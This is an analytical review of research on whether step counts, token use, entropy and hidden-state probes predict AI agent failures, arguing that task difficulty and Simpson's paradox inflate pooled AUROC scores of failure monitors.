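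Even if every run had used its own agent's average number of tokens, successes would still average about 153,000 tokens across all agents and failures about 54,000, because most of the failures come from the GPT-4.1 agents, which used few tokens whatever the outcome. Wang breaks token use down by benchmark and harness only for failed runs, so we can't tell from the breakdown whether a given agent uses fewer tokens when it fails.

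Fan and colleagues found the opposite on the same benchmark, with failed runs averaging 15.8 steps and successful ones 12.6. The difference was concentrated in the longest runs. About nine in ten runs in both groups reached eight steps, but 28.2% of failures reached 16, compared with 15.1% of successes. Both studies mix models, but Fan's is better evidence because all five of its models attempted the same tasks, while the models in Wang's data often attempted different ones. Some customer-service agents may well give up early, but an operator should check whether their own agent does before treating short runs as suspicious.

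### What did token use explain on BrowseComp?

A June 2025 Anthropic post about its multi-agent research system reports a result that seems to contradict most of the evidence above. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a test in which agents search the web for hard-to-find facts. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. The post presents this as a reason to let agents use more tokens. It does not specify what the variance was measured across, which could be individual runs, questions, or the average scores of different set-ups.

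Individual runs are an unlikely candidate. If half the runs succeed, and the average token use of successful and failed runs differs by d standard deviations (measured within each group), the share of variance explained is

r² = d²/(d² + 4)

Reaching 80% requires a d of 4, which would leave almost no overlap between the two groups. For OpenHands on SWE-bench Verified, which had the widest percentage gap in steps, d is only about 0.7. An analysis of average scores could reach 80% much more easily, because averaging over many questions removes most of the variation between individual runs. The data also included more than one model, since model choice was one of the three factors.

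If the units of analysis were average scores, Anthropic's result is compatible with failed runs being longer. In Wang's data from BrowseComp+, a version of the test with a fixed collection of documents, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 2.41 million tokens per run and succeeded 69% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro, in the same harness, averaged 1.29 million and succeeded 55% of the time. The agent that used more tokens succeeded more often, yet across both agents' runs, failures used 2.3 times as many tokens as successes. The success rates are rough because the evaluator had no reference answers for these questions, but the example shows that both patterns can occur in the same runs.

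So an operator cannot use the 80% figure to judge whether a particular long run is likely to fail, though it may be evidence that a larger token budget raises the average score on this kind of search.

### Entropy

Patel and colleagues found higher tool-call entropy in failed runs. Two other studies measure token entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, so their results are not evidence about tool-call entropy.

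Zhao, Chen and Su (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?*, tested six small open models on 165 GAIA questions, as single agents and in four kinds of team. They use "tool-call entropy" to mean token entropy at the steps where a model decides on a tool call. Among the runs with at least one tool call, 303 were correct and 3,389 were wrong. Correct runs started at an entropy of about 0.029 and averaged 0.063, while wrong runs started at about 0.057 and stayed higher. Wrong runs also tended to take more steps. In the single-agent set-up and in every kind of team, accuracy fell as entropy rose.

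This comparison mixes models that differ greatly in ability. The Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters produced about 86% of the correct answers. The other three models rarely got a question right and often could not write a valid tool call. For Llama-3.2-3B, 81.6% of tool calls failed, compared with 13.0% for Qwen3-8B. The higher entropy of wrong runs may therefore largely reflect which models produced them. When Zhao and colleagues ran two causal-discovery methods on the GAIA runs, the only direct cause of correctness that both identified was the success rate of tool calls in the first round, not entropy.

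Zhou and colleagues ran the same model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, in different harnesses on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions with images. The direction of the link between token entropy and failure changed with the harness. In ZeroClaw, wrong runs had higher average token entropy than correct ones. In OpenCode, and when the model answered without tools, there was a long tail of wrong runs with low entropy. In OpenClaw, the two groups largely overlapped. An alarm for high entropy might work in ZeroClaw, but it would miss the long, low-entropy failures in OpenCode.

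Even within OpenCode, whether wrong or correct runs have higher entropy depends on the number of tool calls. Wrong runs with about four calls had the highest entropy, but among runs with six or more, the correct ones had higher entropy.

Zhou and colleagues also measured the share of each run's steps that used tools, which is closer to what tool-call entropy describes. For Gemma in ZeroClaw on Humanity's Last Exam, tool use made up 61.0% of all steps in wrong runs, but all of it came from one run out of 75. When they averaged the share across runs instead, it was 1.3%.

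### Direction by domain and comparison

| Domain | Statistic | What the comparison mixes | Failed compared with successful runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Steps | Tasks; one agent at a time | 12.6% to 82.5% more | *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* |
| Coding | Tokens | Nothing; one model repeats one task | Little difference, except that the cheapest run succeeds slightly less often | Bai and colleagues |
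| Question answering | Steps | Tasks and models | Nearly twice as many | Fan and colleagues |
| Science questions | Output tokens | Tasks; one agent at a time | 1.1 to 11.9 times as many | Zhou and colleagues |
| Function calling | Steps | Tasks and models | 17% fewer | Fan and colleagues |
| Customer service | Steps | Tasks and models | 25% more | Fan and colleagues |
| Customer service | Tokens | Tasks, models and harnesses | Fewer | Wang |
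| Web research | Tokens | Tasks and two models | 2.3 times as many | Wang |
| GAIA questions | Token entropy | Tasks, models and team structures | Higher | Zhao and colleagues |
| Questions with images | Token entropy | Tasks; one agent at a time | Higher, lower or similar, depending on the harness | Zhou and colleagues |

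## How can task difficulty produce the correlation?

As the earlier example of an easy bug and a difficult one showed, task difficulty can make long runs and failed runs coincide even if length has no bearing on success within either task. In a causal diagram, where arrows run from causes to effects, the situation looks like this:

more steps ← task difficulty → failure

No arrow joins steps to failure, yet the two correlate whenever an analyst mixes hard tasks with easy ones.

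There is good evidence that agents fail more often on tasks that need more steps. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) tests six web agents on tasks with a known minimum number of steps. Agents generally explored less successfully as that minimum rose, though the two strongest kept up their performance to higher minimums. The minimum is a property of the task, so it does not rise when an agent takes unnecessary steps.

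The task alone can also largely determine whether an agent succeeds. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) analysed a single agent's attempts at 45,769 coding tasks, with an average of 4.8 attempts per task. The agent solved 49.8% of the tasks every time and 32.5% never, so its results varied between attempts on only 17.7% of them.

### Simpson's paradox

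Suppose one agent makes 100 attempts at an easy task and 100 at a hard one, with these results:

| Task | Successful runs | Their average steps | Failed runs | Their average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 22 | 10 | 18 |
| Hard | 10 | 62 | 90 | 58 |
| Both together | 100 | 26 | 100 | 54 |

On each task, successful runs are four steps longer than failed ones, but in the pooled data they are 28 steps shorter. The pooled average is (90 × 22 + 10 × 62)/100 = 26 steps for successful runs and (10 × 18 + 90 × 58)/100 = 54 steps for failed runs. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses in the combined data. The statistician Edward Simpson described it in 1951.

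The 28-step gap between failed and successful runs has two components. The first comes from the mix of tasks. The hard task accounts for 90% of the failures but only 10% of the successes, a difference of 80 percentage points, and its runs take 40 more steps than the easy task's whatever the outcome. This makes failed runs 0.8 × 40 = 32 steps longer on average. The second comes from the difference within each task, where failed runs are four steps shorter than successful ones, which reduces the gap to 28.

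Less extreme success rates can also hide the pattern. With rates of 55% and 45%, the difference in shares would be ten points, which contributes 0.1 × 40 = 4 steps, and the pooled gap would be exactly zero. Any larger difference in success rates between the two tasks would make failed runs look longer in the pooled data.

The same thing happens to the AUROC. If every run took exactly the average number of steps for its group, using step count as a risk score would rank 8,100 of the 10,000 pairs of failed and successful runs correctly, giving an AUROC of 0.81. Within either task, it would rank every pair incorrectly, giving an AUROC of 0. An operator who used it to stop the longest attempts at the hard task would stop the ten successful ones first.

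### Nineteen agents on the same 500 bugs

Mehtiyev and Assunção tested whether the gap between failed and successful coding runs remains when task difficulty is held constant. They downloaded 9,374 runs from the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, where 19 agents had each attempted the same 500 tasks once, although three agents were missing some runs. Between them, the agents used eight harnesses and 14 models, and their success rates ranged from 15.1% to 79.2%. Because nearly every agent attempted every task, Mehtiyev and Assunção could compare runs in two ways.

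They first fixed the agent and compared its successful runs with its failed runs across all the tasks. Failed runs were longer for every one of the 19 agents, by 14.0% to 111.9%. Six of the agents show the range:

| Harness and model | Success rate | Extra steps in failed runs | AUROC of step count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 71.8% | 14.0% | 0.62 |
| Skywork, Qwen-32B | 38.1% | 18.9% | 0.59 |
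| SWE-agent, Claude 3 Opus | 15.1% | 20.4% | 0.75 |
| Sonar, Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2% | 30.5% | 0.72 |
| Trae, Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.5% | 65.1% | 0.66 |
| SWE-agent, LM-32B | 40.2% | 111.9% | 0.78 |

The last column gives the AUROC, calculated as (1 + delta)/2 from the Cliff's delta that Mehtiyev and Assunção report. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random failed run is longer than a random successful one, minus the chance that it is shorter. The two right-hand columns often rank the agents' gaps differently. Trae's failed runs were 65.1% longer on average, yet step count separated failures from successes less well for Trae than for Claude 3 Opus, whose failed runs were 20.4% longer. As in the OpenClaw results, a few very long failures may have raised Trae's average.

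This comparison doesn't control for difficulty, and an agent's failures are mostly on harder bugs. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that every agent took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved. The rank correlation between an agent's step count and the task's success rate ranged from −0.13 to −0.57. They attribute the gap to difficulty, which probably explains a large part of it. But these coefficients include both successful and failed runs, so an agent that took more steps whenever it failed would also produce a negative coefficient. Repeating the calculation on successful runs alone would show how strongly step count is related to difficulty when the agent succeeds.

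Next they compared the agents that solved a task with the agents that failed the same task. This is only possible for the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed. No agent solved 55 of the other tasks, and every agent solved the remaining 29. On the 416 tasks, successful agents averaged 44.0 steps and failed agents 39.6. The successful agents took more steps on 263 of these tasks (63%), far too many to be due to chance.

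### Do stronger agents simply work longer?

Mehtiyev and Assunção overstate their result when they write in their abstract that the link between length and failure reverses once they control for difficulty. Their second comparison fixes the task but, unlike the first, does not fix the agent. When 18 of 19 agents solve a bug, the one that fails is likely to be among the weakest, and when only one solves it, that one is likely to be among the strongest. The second comparison therefore mostly compares strong agents with weak ones, and may show only that the strong agents in this collection take more steps on all tasks.

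Simpson's paradox can also make successful runs longer on average than failed ones, even when every agent would take more steps if it failed. Suppose ten strong agents and ten weak agents each attempt the same bug once. A strong agent takes 50 steps if it succeeds and 56 if it fails, while a weak agent takes 30 if it succeeds and 36 if it fails. Nine strong agents and one weak agent succeed. The successful runs then average 48 steps and the failed runs 38.

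Some of the figures fit this explanation. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 66.6% of the tasks in SWE-agent and 70.4% in OpenHands, with median run lengths of 56 and 60 steps respectively. Both medians are well above the average for successful agents on contested tasks, and even further above the average for failed ones. Comparing every agent's average run length with its success rate would test the explanation more directly. Part of the 4.4-step difference may also come from the harnesses, which differ in what an agent can do in one step.

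Stronger agents do not always work longer. On *WorldBench* (2026), which tests agents in several languages, all nine models generally succeeded less often on longer runs, and the weaker models more often produced long runs that failed. Bai and colleagues found that the model with the lowest accuracy used the most tokens. If the fixed-task comparison used agents like these, failed runs could well be longer than successful ones. Its result depends on which agents it includes, so it cannot support a general rule that longer runs succeed more often on a given task.

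In the body of the paper, Mehtiyev and Assunção write more carefully that length reflects both task difficulty and agent capability. Their data cannot completely separate the two. Each agent ran only once on each task, so no successful run can be compared with a failed run by the same agent on the same bug. They acknowledge that they also cannot measure how much results vary by chance between attempts.

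An analyst could still subtract the agent's average length and the task's average length from the length of each run, then check whether the remainder is related to success. This would be better than either comparison alone, but it would assume that a given task adds the same number of steps for every agent, even though agents have different strengths and blind spots. Comparing repeated attempts by one agent at one task avoids this assumption, which is why Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues base their study on such attempts.

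### Measuring difficulty

Without repeated attempts, an analyst has to measure difficulty and compare runs of similarly hard tasks. A poor measure leaves much of the confounding in place. If the easy and hard tasks in the two-task example had the same difficulty label, the failed runs would still look 28 steps longer after adjusting for the label.

Researchers often estimate a coding task's difficulty from the size of the developers' own patch. Others use SWE-bench Verified's expert time estimates, which *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) groups into easy (under 15 minutes), medium (15 minutes to an hour) and hard (an hour or more). In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, patch size had a rank correlation of only −0.38 with the share of agents that solved a task.

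They also found 12 tasks that no agent solved, although each fix changed at most ten lines in one file. One is a bug in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, that doubled a figure's resolution every time a user saved and reloaded it on certain screens. The developers fixed it with three lines in the code that saves the figure. The best agent found the right file and understood the doubling, but then edited four other files to try to prevent the resolution from changing in the first place. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the 12 tasks with 25 equally simple-looking ones that every agent solved, and found no significant difference in the number of changed lines (4.75 on average against 3.76).

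They say that people had labelled the 12 tasks easy, but eight are labelled medium. They also argue that the 12 invalidate earlier conclusions linking patch complexity to difficulty, but 2.4% of the benchmark is too little evidence for that. The exceptions show that a small patch does not guarantee an easy task. Patches can still be informative about most tasks, particularly if one looks at more than their size.

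Al-Haque and Johnson did this with the large set of runs from a single agent. They described each task by 54 features of the developers' patch, the repository (the project's collection of code) and the text of the request, then trained a model to predict whether the agent would solve the task at least once. The model reached an AUROC of 0.863 on tasks held back from training. The patch features alone gave 0.846, while the request features gave only 0.599. The three most useful patch features were the number of deleted lines, the number of separate edits and the distance between them. A fix scattered around the code is apparently harder than one of the same size in a single place.

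The repository features alone gave 0.839, which may overstate how well they predict success. Al-Haque and Johnson split the data by task, so tasks from one repository could appear in both the training and test sets. Exact file and folder counts nearly identify a repository, so the model may have learned which projects the agent does poorly on without learning what makes a project difficult.

#### Estimating difficulty from other agents' results

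A more direct approach estimates difficulty from who solved what. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β on the same scale. In its simplest form,

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β))

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. If its ability is two units higher, the chance is 88%, and if it is two units lower, 12%. Fitting software searches for the abilities and difficulties that best match the recorded successes and failures. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* page, a model of this kind, fitted without logs to 80% of the results of 134 agents, predicted the other 20% with an AUROC of 0.941.

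This method needs results for the task, which a new task doesn't have. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predict a new task's difficulty from its contents. They first fit the model above to past results. A language model then grades each task on 15 criteria, such as how much specialist knowledge it needs and how easy a solution is to check, and a second model turns the task's text into a list of numbers. They train a linear regression to predict β from the grades and these numbers. The predicted β and an agent's known ability together give the agent's chance of success before the run starts.

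The regression reached an AUROC of 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified tasks it had not seen. That is high for a prediction made before the agent takes its first step, but two details affect how to interpret it.

The inputs include the developers' fix and the tests that grade the patch, which a benchmark designer has but an operator about to run an agent on an unsolved bug does not. With only the problem description as input, the figure was 0.786.

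The appropriate baseline is also well above an AUROC of 0.5. Ge and colleagues pool runs from many agents, so a predictor can do quite well using only each agent's average success rate. With every task given the same difficulty, such a predictor had an AUROC of 0.718. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) reports almost the same figure, 0.715, for constant difficulty across 17 benchmarks. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the latter figure to 0.806, although this does not distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark.

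Krsteski and Meyer therefore prefer to check whether predictions correctly rank the tasks within a benchmark by difficulty. Their own predictor, which uses task descriptions but not the reference solution, achieved a rank correlation of 0.399 with fitted difficulty, and 0.225 on benchmarks absent from its training data. Difficulty is therefore predictable enough in advance to explain much of the pooled correlation, but adjusting for such a rough prediction would still leave a lot of confounding.

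#### Hard, or broken?

A task can also have a low success rate because it is flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix need not have. For instance, one set of tests imported a function by a name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

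One would expect such flaws in tasks like the 12 simple-looking ones that defeated every agent. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined the best agents' patches and concluded that ten of the 12 failed because of poor judgement about where to change the code. That may be right, but a test that accepts a repair in only one place could produce some of the same failures.

Success rates alone cannot distinguish hard tasks from flawed ones. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) covers tasks that the organisers of a command-line benchmark rejected. Agents succeeded in 17% of attempts at the ambiguous or underspecified tasks and 18% of attempts at those with broken or unpredictable set-ups. A benchmark designer looking only at those rates might mistake these for excellent hard tasks.

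The correlation between run length and failure depends on why tasks are hard. A bug that is hard to locate makes runs longer and more likely to fail. A hidden test that rejects correct patches also makes runs fail, but not necessarily longer, because the agent never sees the test and may finish a correct fix quickly. These short failures can shrink the difference in length between failed and successful runs. Two benchmarks with the same success rates could therefore show different correlations.

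Difficulty also depends on an agent's training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, a Django task, required a parameter called edit_only that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from Django's later development. Krsteski and Meyer found that agents in their data solved the same task only 9% of the time, much less often than their predictor implied. A single difficulty score cannot describe a task that is close to unfair for most agents but manageable for a model that learned the answer in training.

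### Difficulty before the run and struggle during it

Difficulty exists before the agent takes its first step. Struggle happens during the run: the agent misreads the bug, edits the wrong file, causes an error and tries to repair the damage. A hard task makes struggle more likely, but two attempts at the same task can differ greatly in how much of it they contain. A fuller diagram has struggle on the path from difficulty to failure:

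task difficulty → struggle → failure

Struggle also lengthens the run. An analyst testing whether length helps to identify failing runs should adjust for difficulty but not for struggle, because length may be a sign of struggle.

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at one task. In 50 of them it goes astray early, takes 60 steps and succeeds 20% of the time. In the other 50 it takes 30 steps and succeeds 80% of the time. The successful runs average 36 steps and the failed runs 54. Task difficulty can't explain this difference, since every attempt is at the same task, and an operator could use the difference to predict failure. If an analyst also controls for whether the agent went astray, the difference vanishes because all the runs in each group have the same length. The analyst then wrongly concludes that length doesn't help predict failure.

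Adjusting for a consequence of a harmful factor can even make the factor look protective. Babies whose mothers smoke are more likely to have a low birth weight, which is associated with higher infant mortality. Among babies of low birth weight, however, those whose mothers smoke die less often than the rest, because low birth weight in the other babies is more often caused by something worse than smoking, such as a birth defect. Similarly, among runs with many errors, those on hard tasks might succeed more often than those on easy ones, since an agent that makes many errors on an easy task may have misunderstood it completely.

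To test whether extra steps themselves cause failure, an analyst would ideally hold fixed any early misunderstanding that led to both the extra steps and the failure. This is difficult because the signs of struggle in logs are mostly errors, repeated edits and failed tests, which accumulate as a run goes on. Adjusting for them is therefore close to adjusting for the length of the run.

Some measures of task difficulty partly reflect how much the agent struggled, which an analyst may not notice. Krsteski and Meyer point out that benchmarks often estimate difficulty from the number of actions or the time agents take. If the estimate includes the run under study, adjusting for difficulty removes part of that run's own length from the analysis. A task's failure rate has a similar problem when it includes the outcome the analyst is trying to predict.

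Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore exclude the current run from its task's failure rate when predicting across tasks. On the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench, each agent had about four attempts per task, so a run's own outcome makes up about a quarter of that rate. Across 18 combinations of domain, model and configuration, the failure rate predicted results with a median AUROC of 0.954 when it included the run's own outcome and 0.855 when it did not.

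## What do the statistics predict when one agent repeats one task?

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compare one agent's successful and failed runs of the same task to measure how much of a failure predictor's score comes from detecting hard tasks and how much comes from detecting runs that are going wrong.

They illustrate the difference with two bugs in Django. An agent attempted each bug ten times, fixing the easier one in nine attempts and the harder one in only one. Imagine a run-blind predictor, which ignores the run and uses the task's failure rate as its risk score. It gives every attempt at the easier bug a score of 0.1 and every attempt at the harder bug 0.9. With ten failures and ten successes in total, there are 100 pairs of one failed and one successful run:

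- 81 pairs combine a failure on the harder bug with a success on the easier one. The failure has the higher score, so the order is correct.
- One pair combines the only failure on the easier bug with the only success on the harder one, and the order is wrong.
- 18 pairs combine a failure and a success on the same bug, nine pairs for each bug. The scores are tied, so each pair counts as half correct.

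The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although it is exactly 0.50 for each bug on its own. The predictor identifies the harder bug, but not which attempt at it will fail.

### Splitting the pooled AUROC

The AUROC over all runs is a weighted average of two others:

A_pool = w A_within + (1 − w) A_cross

A_within is the AUROC over pairs in which the same model attempted the same task, and A_cross is the AUROC over all other pairs. The weight w is the fraction of all pairs that fall in the same-model, same-task group:

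w = Σ P_u N_u / (Σ P_u × Σ N_u)

Here P_u and N_u are the numbers of failed and successful runs by one model on one task. In the Django example, w is 18/100, A_within is 0.5 and A_cross is 81/82, or about 0.988. The weighted average is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

The weight w shrinks quickly as a benchmark adds tasks. Suppose an agent attempts 500 tasks ten times each and succeeds in half the attempts at every task. Each failed run is then paired with 2,500 successful runs, only five of which are on the same task, so w is 5/2,500, or 0.002. Real benchmarks have lower values because the agent always succeeds or always fails at many tasks, and these tasks contribute no same-task pairs. If every task has the same number of runs, w equals the share of the variance in outcomes that lies within tasks, divided by the number of tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed one collection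 with 500 tasks and a w of 0.00068, so about a third of its variance lies within tasks and two thirds between them.

Same-task pairs have so little weight that the pooled AUROC is almost identical to A_cross. If a monitor went from guessing to perfect accuracy on those pairs and its other rankings stayed the same, its pooled AUROC would rise by 0.00034, which a developer tracking only that figure would miss.

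Even when w is tiny, a high pooled score may not come from task difficulty, because a monitor that detected failing runs would also rank many pairs from different tasks correctly. Only A_within can distinguish the two explanations, and calculating it requires repeated attempts of the same task.

### How well can a predictor do without the run?

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues mainly used five collections of runs. The two on SWE-bench Verified come from *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, in which Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) ran two open models up to ten times per task in the mini-swe-agent harness. In the table, "Mixed" is the share of model–task combinations with at least one success and one failure.

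| Runs | Models | Number of runs | Tasks | Mixed | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | Three Llama-3 models | 80,036 | 3,591 | 22.0% | 0.00025 |
| SWE-rebench (coding) | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 6,306 | 27.6% | 0.000034 |
| LiveClawBench (assistant tasks) | 17 models | 6,834 | 134 | 21.9% | 0.000088 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Laguna-XS.2 | 5,000 | 500 | 40.6% | 0.00068 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5,000 | 500 | 34.8% | Not reported |

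On the SWE-agent runs, a predictor that used only the model's failure rate on the task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 and a within-task AUROC of 0.500. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues call this predictor a difficulty oracle because it uses results that an operator would not have for a new task.

They calculated the pooled score without the current run's outcome, as on τ²-Bench, but doing the same within tasks would distort the result. On the easier Django bug, nine attempts succeeded and one failed. For each successful attempt, the other nine include one failure, so the predicted risk is 1/9. For the failed attempt, the other nine all succeeded, so the predicted risk is 0. The failure would always have a lower predicted risk than the successes, making the AUROC 0 by arithmetic alone. They therefore gave every attempt the same failure rate in the within-task comparison, which makes 0.5 the correct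 score for a predictor with no information about the run.

Predictors that an operator could use on a new task did less well than the oracle. One based on the bug report and project name had a pooled AUROC of 0.598 on the SWE-agent runs and 0.616 on SWE-rebench. LiveClawBench's tasks came sorted into three difficulty tiers, which had failure rates of 31%, 71% and 96%. A task's tier and subject area gave a pooled AUROC of 0.826. Differences between tasks mattered much more than differences between models. Knowing only which of the 17 models made the attempt gave 0.568, and adding the model to the task information raised 0.826 only to 0.845.

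On LiveClawBench, predictors that used the early part of the run had pooled AUROCs of 0.732 to 0.752, lower than that of the difficulty tiers, and within-task AUROCs of 0.498 to 0.542. A developer choosing by pooled AUROC would pick the difficulty tiers, which cannot distinguish one attempt at a task from another.

On LiveClawBench, features from a complete run added little to predictions based on the model's other attempts at the same task. The other attempts alone gave a pooled AUROC of 0.894, the run's features alone gave 0.726, and the two together gave 0.923. Within tasks, the run's features gave an AUROC of 0.587.

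### What the run itself adds

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained predictors on the first few turns of the SWE-agent runs, where a turn is one model response and its result. The features included message lengths, error words, repetition, the variety of tools and the words in the log, so the predictors used more than execution statistics. No task appeared in both the training and test data.

| Turns observed | Runs | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
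|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79,929 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 77,951 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 63,657 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 35,554 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

After two turns, the predictor was only slightly better than chance at distinguishing failing attempts from successful ones at the same task. After 20 turns, it ranked about 65 of every 100 same-task pairs correctly. A predictor trained specifically to rank attempts at the same task did little better early on, scoring 0.535 after three turns and 0.547 after five.

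The SWE-rebench runs showed no such improvement. Within-task AUROC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from two turns to 20, while the pooled score was between 0.660 and 0.672. The predictor's use of only eight features for these runs does not seem to be the reason. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues limited the SWE-agent predictor to the same eight, its within-task scores changed by at most 0.035.

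#### Is length useless within a task?

In the Laguna-XS.2 runs, length features alone (the number of tokens so far, its logarithm and the number of turns) had a within-task AUROC of 0.502 to 0.503 after one, three, five and ten turns, where 0.5 is chance. Yet their pooled AUROC was 0.03 to 0.09 higher than that of the best predictor based on the model's internal activity.

The paper concludes that length has essentially no predictive value once the task and model are fixed, but its result is narrower. Every run was cut at the same turn, so only the number of tokens could vary. The test shows that an attempt that has used more tokens by its tenth turn is no more likely to fail. It does not show whether attempts that eventually take 80 steps fail more often than attempts that take 40. Behavioural features from complete runs in the two SWE-bench Verified collections reached 0.656 within tasks,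 so the later part of a run does contain some information about the outcome.

Leaving out long runs may also have weakened any effect of length. To save memory, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues excluded Laguna-XS.2 runs of more than 16,000 tokens from their analysis of internal activity, which left 142 of the 203 mixed tasks. This cutoff may have removed many runs, since the median run in Silva and colleagues' full dataset, which also covers a second benchmark, had 36,000 tokens.

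*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) shows that length can easily produce a high score when the analysis treats each step as a separate observation. A 50-step failure contributes 50 failing steps and a 10-step success contributes 10 successful ones, so every step after the tenth belongs to the failure. Step number and output length alone had pooled AUROCs of 0.787 in the simulated household ALFWorld, 0.855 in the text game TextWorld and 0.799 in the simulated shop WebShop. In ALFWorld and TextWorld, they scored higher than the confidence ratings of a model that Hathidara trained to predict its own success.

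When Hathidara trained an agent while it acted in ALFWorld, the agent's confidence over the first three steps became a better predictor in the pooled comparison, with AUROC rising from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. The improvement came mainly from ranking tasks against each other. Among attempts at the same task, AUROC was 0.606 before training and 0.585 to 0.661 afterwards, which is no clear gain. Only about 20 tasks had mixed outcomes, so the test could easily have missed a modest gain. In TextWorld, within-task AUROC for confidence over the first three steps rose by 0.07. The gain was largest at the first step, where every attempt starts from the same description and only the agent's choice of action can differ.

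### Do published monitors do better?

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested other researchers' monitors. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, convert each run into a sequence of activities, such as searching and editing, and map which activities tend to follow which. A classifier then predicts failure from how often each activity occurs in the run and how unusual the transitions between activities are. They report pooled AUROCs of 0.941 for telecom customer service and 0.799 for SWE-agent runs, where run length alone gave 0.659.

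A reconstruction of this monitor scored 0.806 on complete SWE-agent runs, close to the published figure. Given only the first turn, it scored 0.565 in the pooled comparison and 0.507 when the task and model were held fixed. Most of the drop from 0.806 comes from cutting the run to one turn, so the monitor may still be useful on complete runs.

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) predicts the outcomes of benchmark runs so that developers can stop them early and save money. The predictor's features include counts of steps, actions and tools, the words in the log and, where available, comparisons with the correct solution. The test agents are new to the predictor, but it was trained on other agents' attempts at the same tasks, so it can learn which tasks are hard. Using task difficulty is reasonable for estimating a new agent's benchmark score, which depends on all the tasks together,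 but the test provides little evidence of whether the predictor can recognise a failing attempt.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues retrained EarlyEval on SWE-rebench and tested it on new tasks. Before the agent had done anything, EarlyEval's pooled AUROC was as high as 0.72, but its within-task AUROC was 0.500. Through the first five steps, different versions had within-task AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.52. Even with complete runs, these stayed below 0.58, while the pooled AUROC reached 0.77.

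Activity counts added almost nothing to EarlyEval's other features. When Shi and colleagues removed all 37 of them on SWE-bench Verified, the share of runs EarlyEval could stop early changed from 34.8% to 35.3%, and the accuracy of its predictions for those runs changed from 95.0% to 94.8%. Removing every feature of the agent's behaviour, including errors and the timing of edits, reduced the share to 23.4%.

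A better test of run-level prediction would train the monitor on both successes and failures at the same task. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) do this for part of their training, matching attempts that are about equally far along. Their monitor, FailFast, is a small language model that reads the bug report and the agent's latest steps. It raises no alarm during the first 20 steps.

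With Qwen3.6-27B as the agent and a threshold meant to interrupt 25% of successful runs, FailFast caught 68.3% of failing runs on new bugs. A rule based only on step count caught 50.9%. A version of FailFast that used the bug report and how far the run had progressed, but not the recent steps, caught 56.3%, so the recent steps added 12 percentage points. But these results pool different bugs, and the agent's steps can also indicate that a bug is hard, so some of the improvement may come from task difficulty.

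### Could the model's internal activity reveal more?

An agent might be heading for failure before its log shows any sign of it. Researchers look for earlier signs in the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it calculates as it processes text. They train a probe, usually a simple classifier, to predict the outcome from those numbers.

In *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), probes predicted outcomes in the crafting game TextCraft after just one round of interaction, with AUROCs of 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. After the same round, predictors based on log features, such as message length and error messages, were barely better than guessing.

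These results could largely reflect task difficulty, because the hidden states contain information about what the agent has to craft and the log features contain little. Ruan and colleagues put each task in only the training data or only the test data, which prevents a probe from memorising particular tasks, but it could still learn that recipes with many ingredients tend to fail. They had eight attempts at each TextCraft task, enough to calculate a within-task score for tasks with mixed outcomes.

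Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated such scores for the two SWE-bench Verified collections, using hidden states from four layers after one, three, five and ten turns. The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Only one of the Qwen probes, at 0.551, remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The probes did recover other information, identifying the project with an AUROC of up to 1.00 and explaining up to 98% of the variance in run length. When the researchers added a feature that revealed the outcome, the probe detected it immediately, so a fault in the method is unlikely to explain the weak results.

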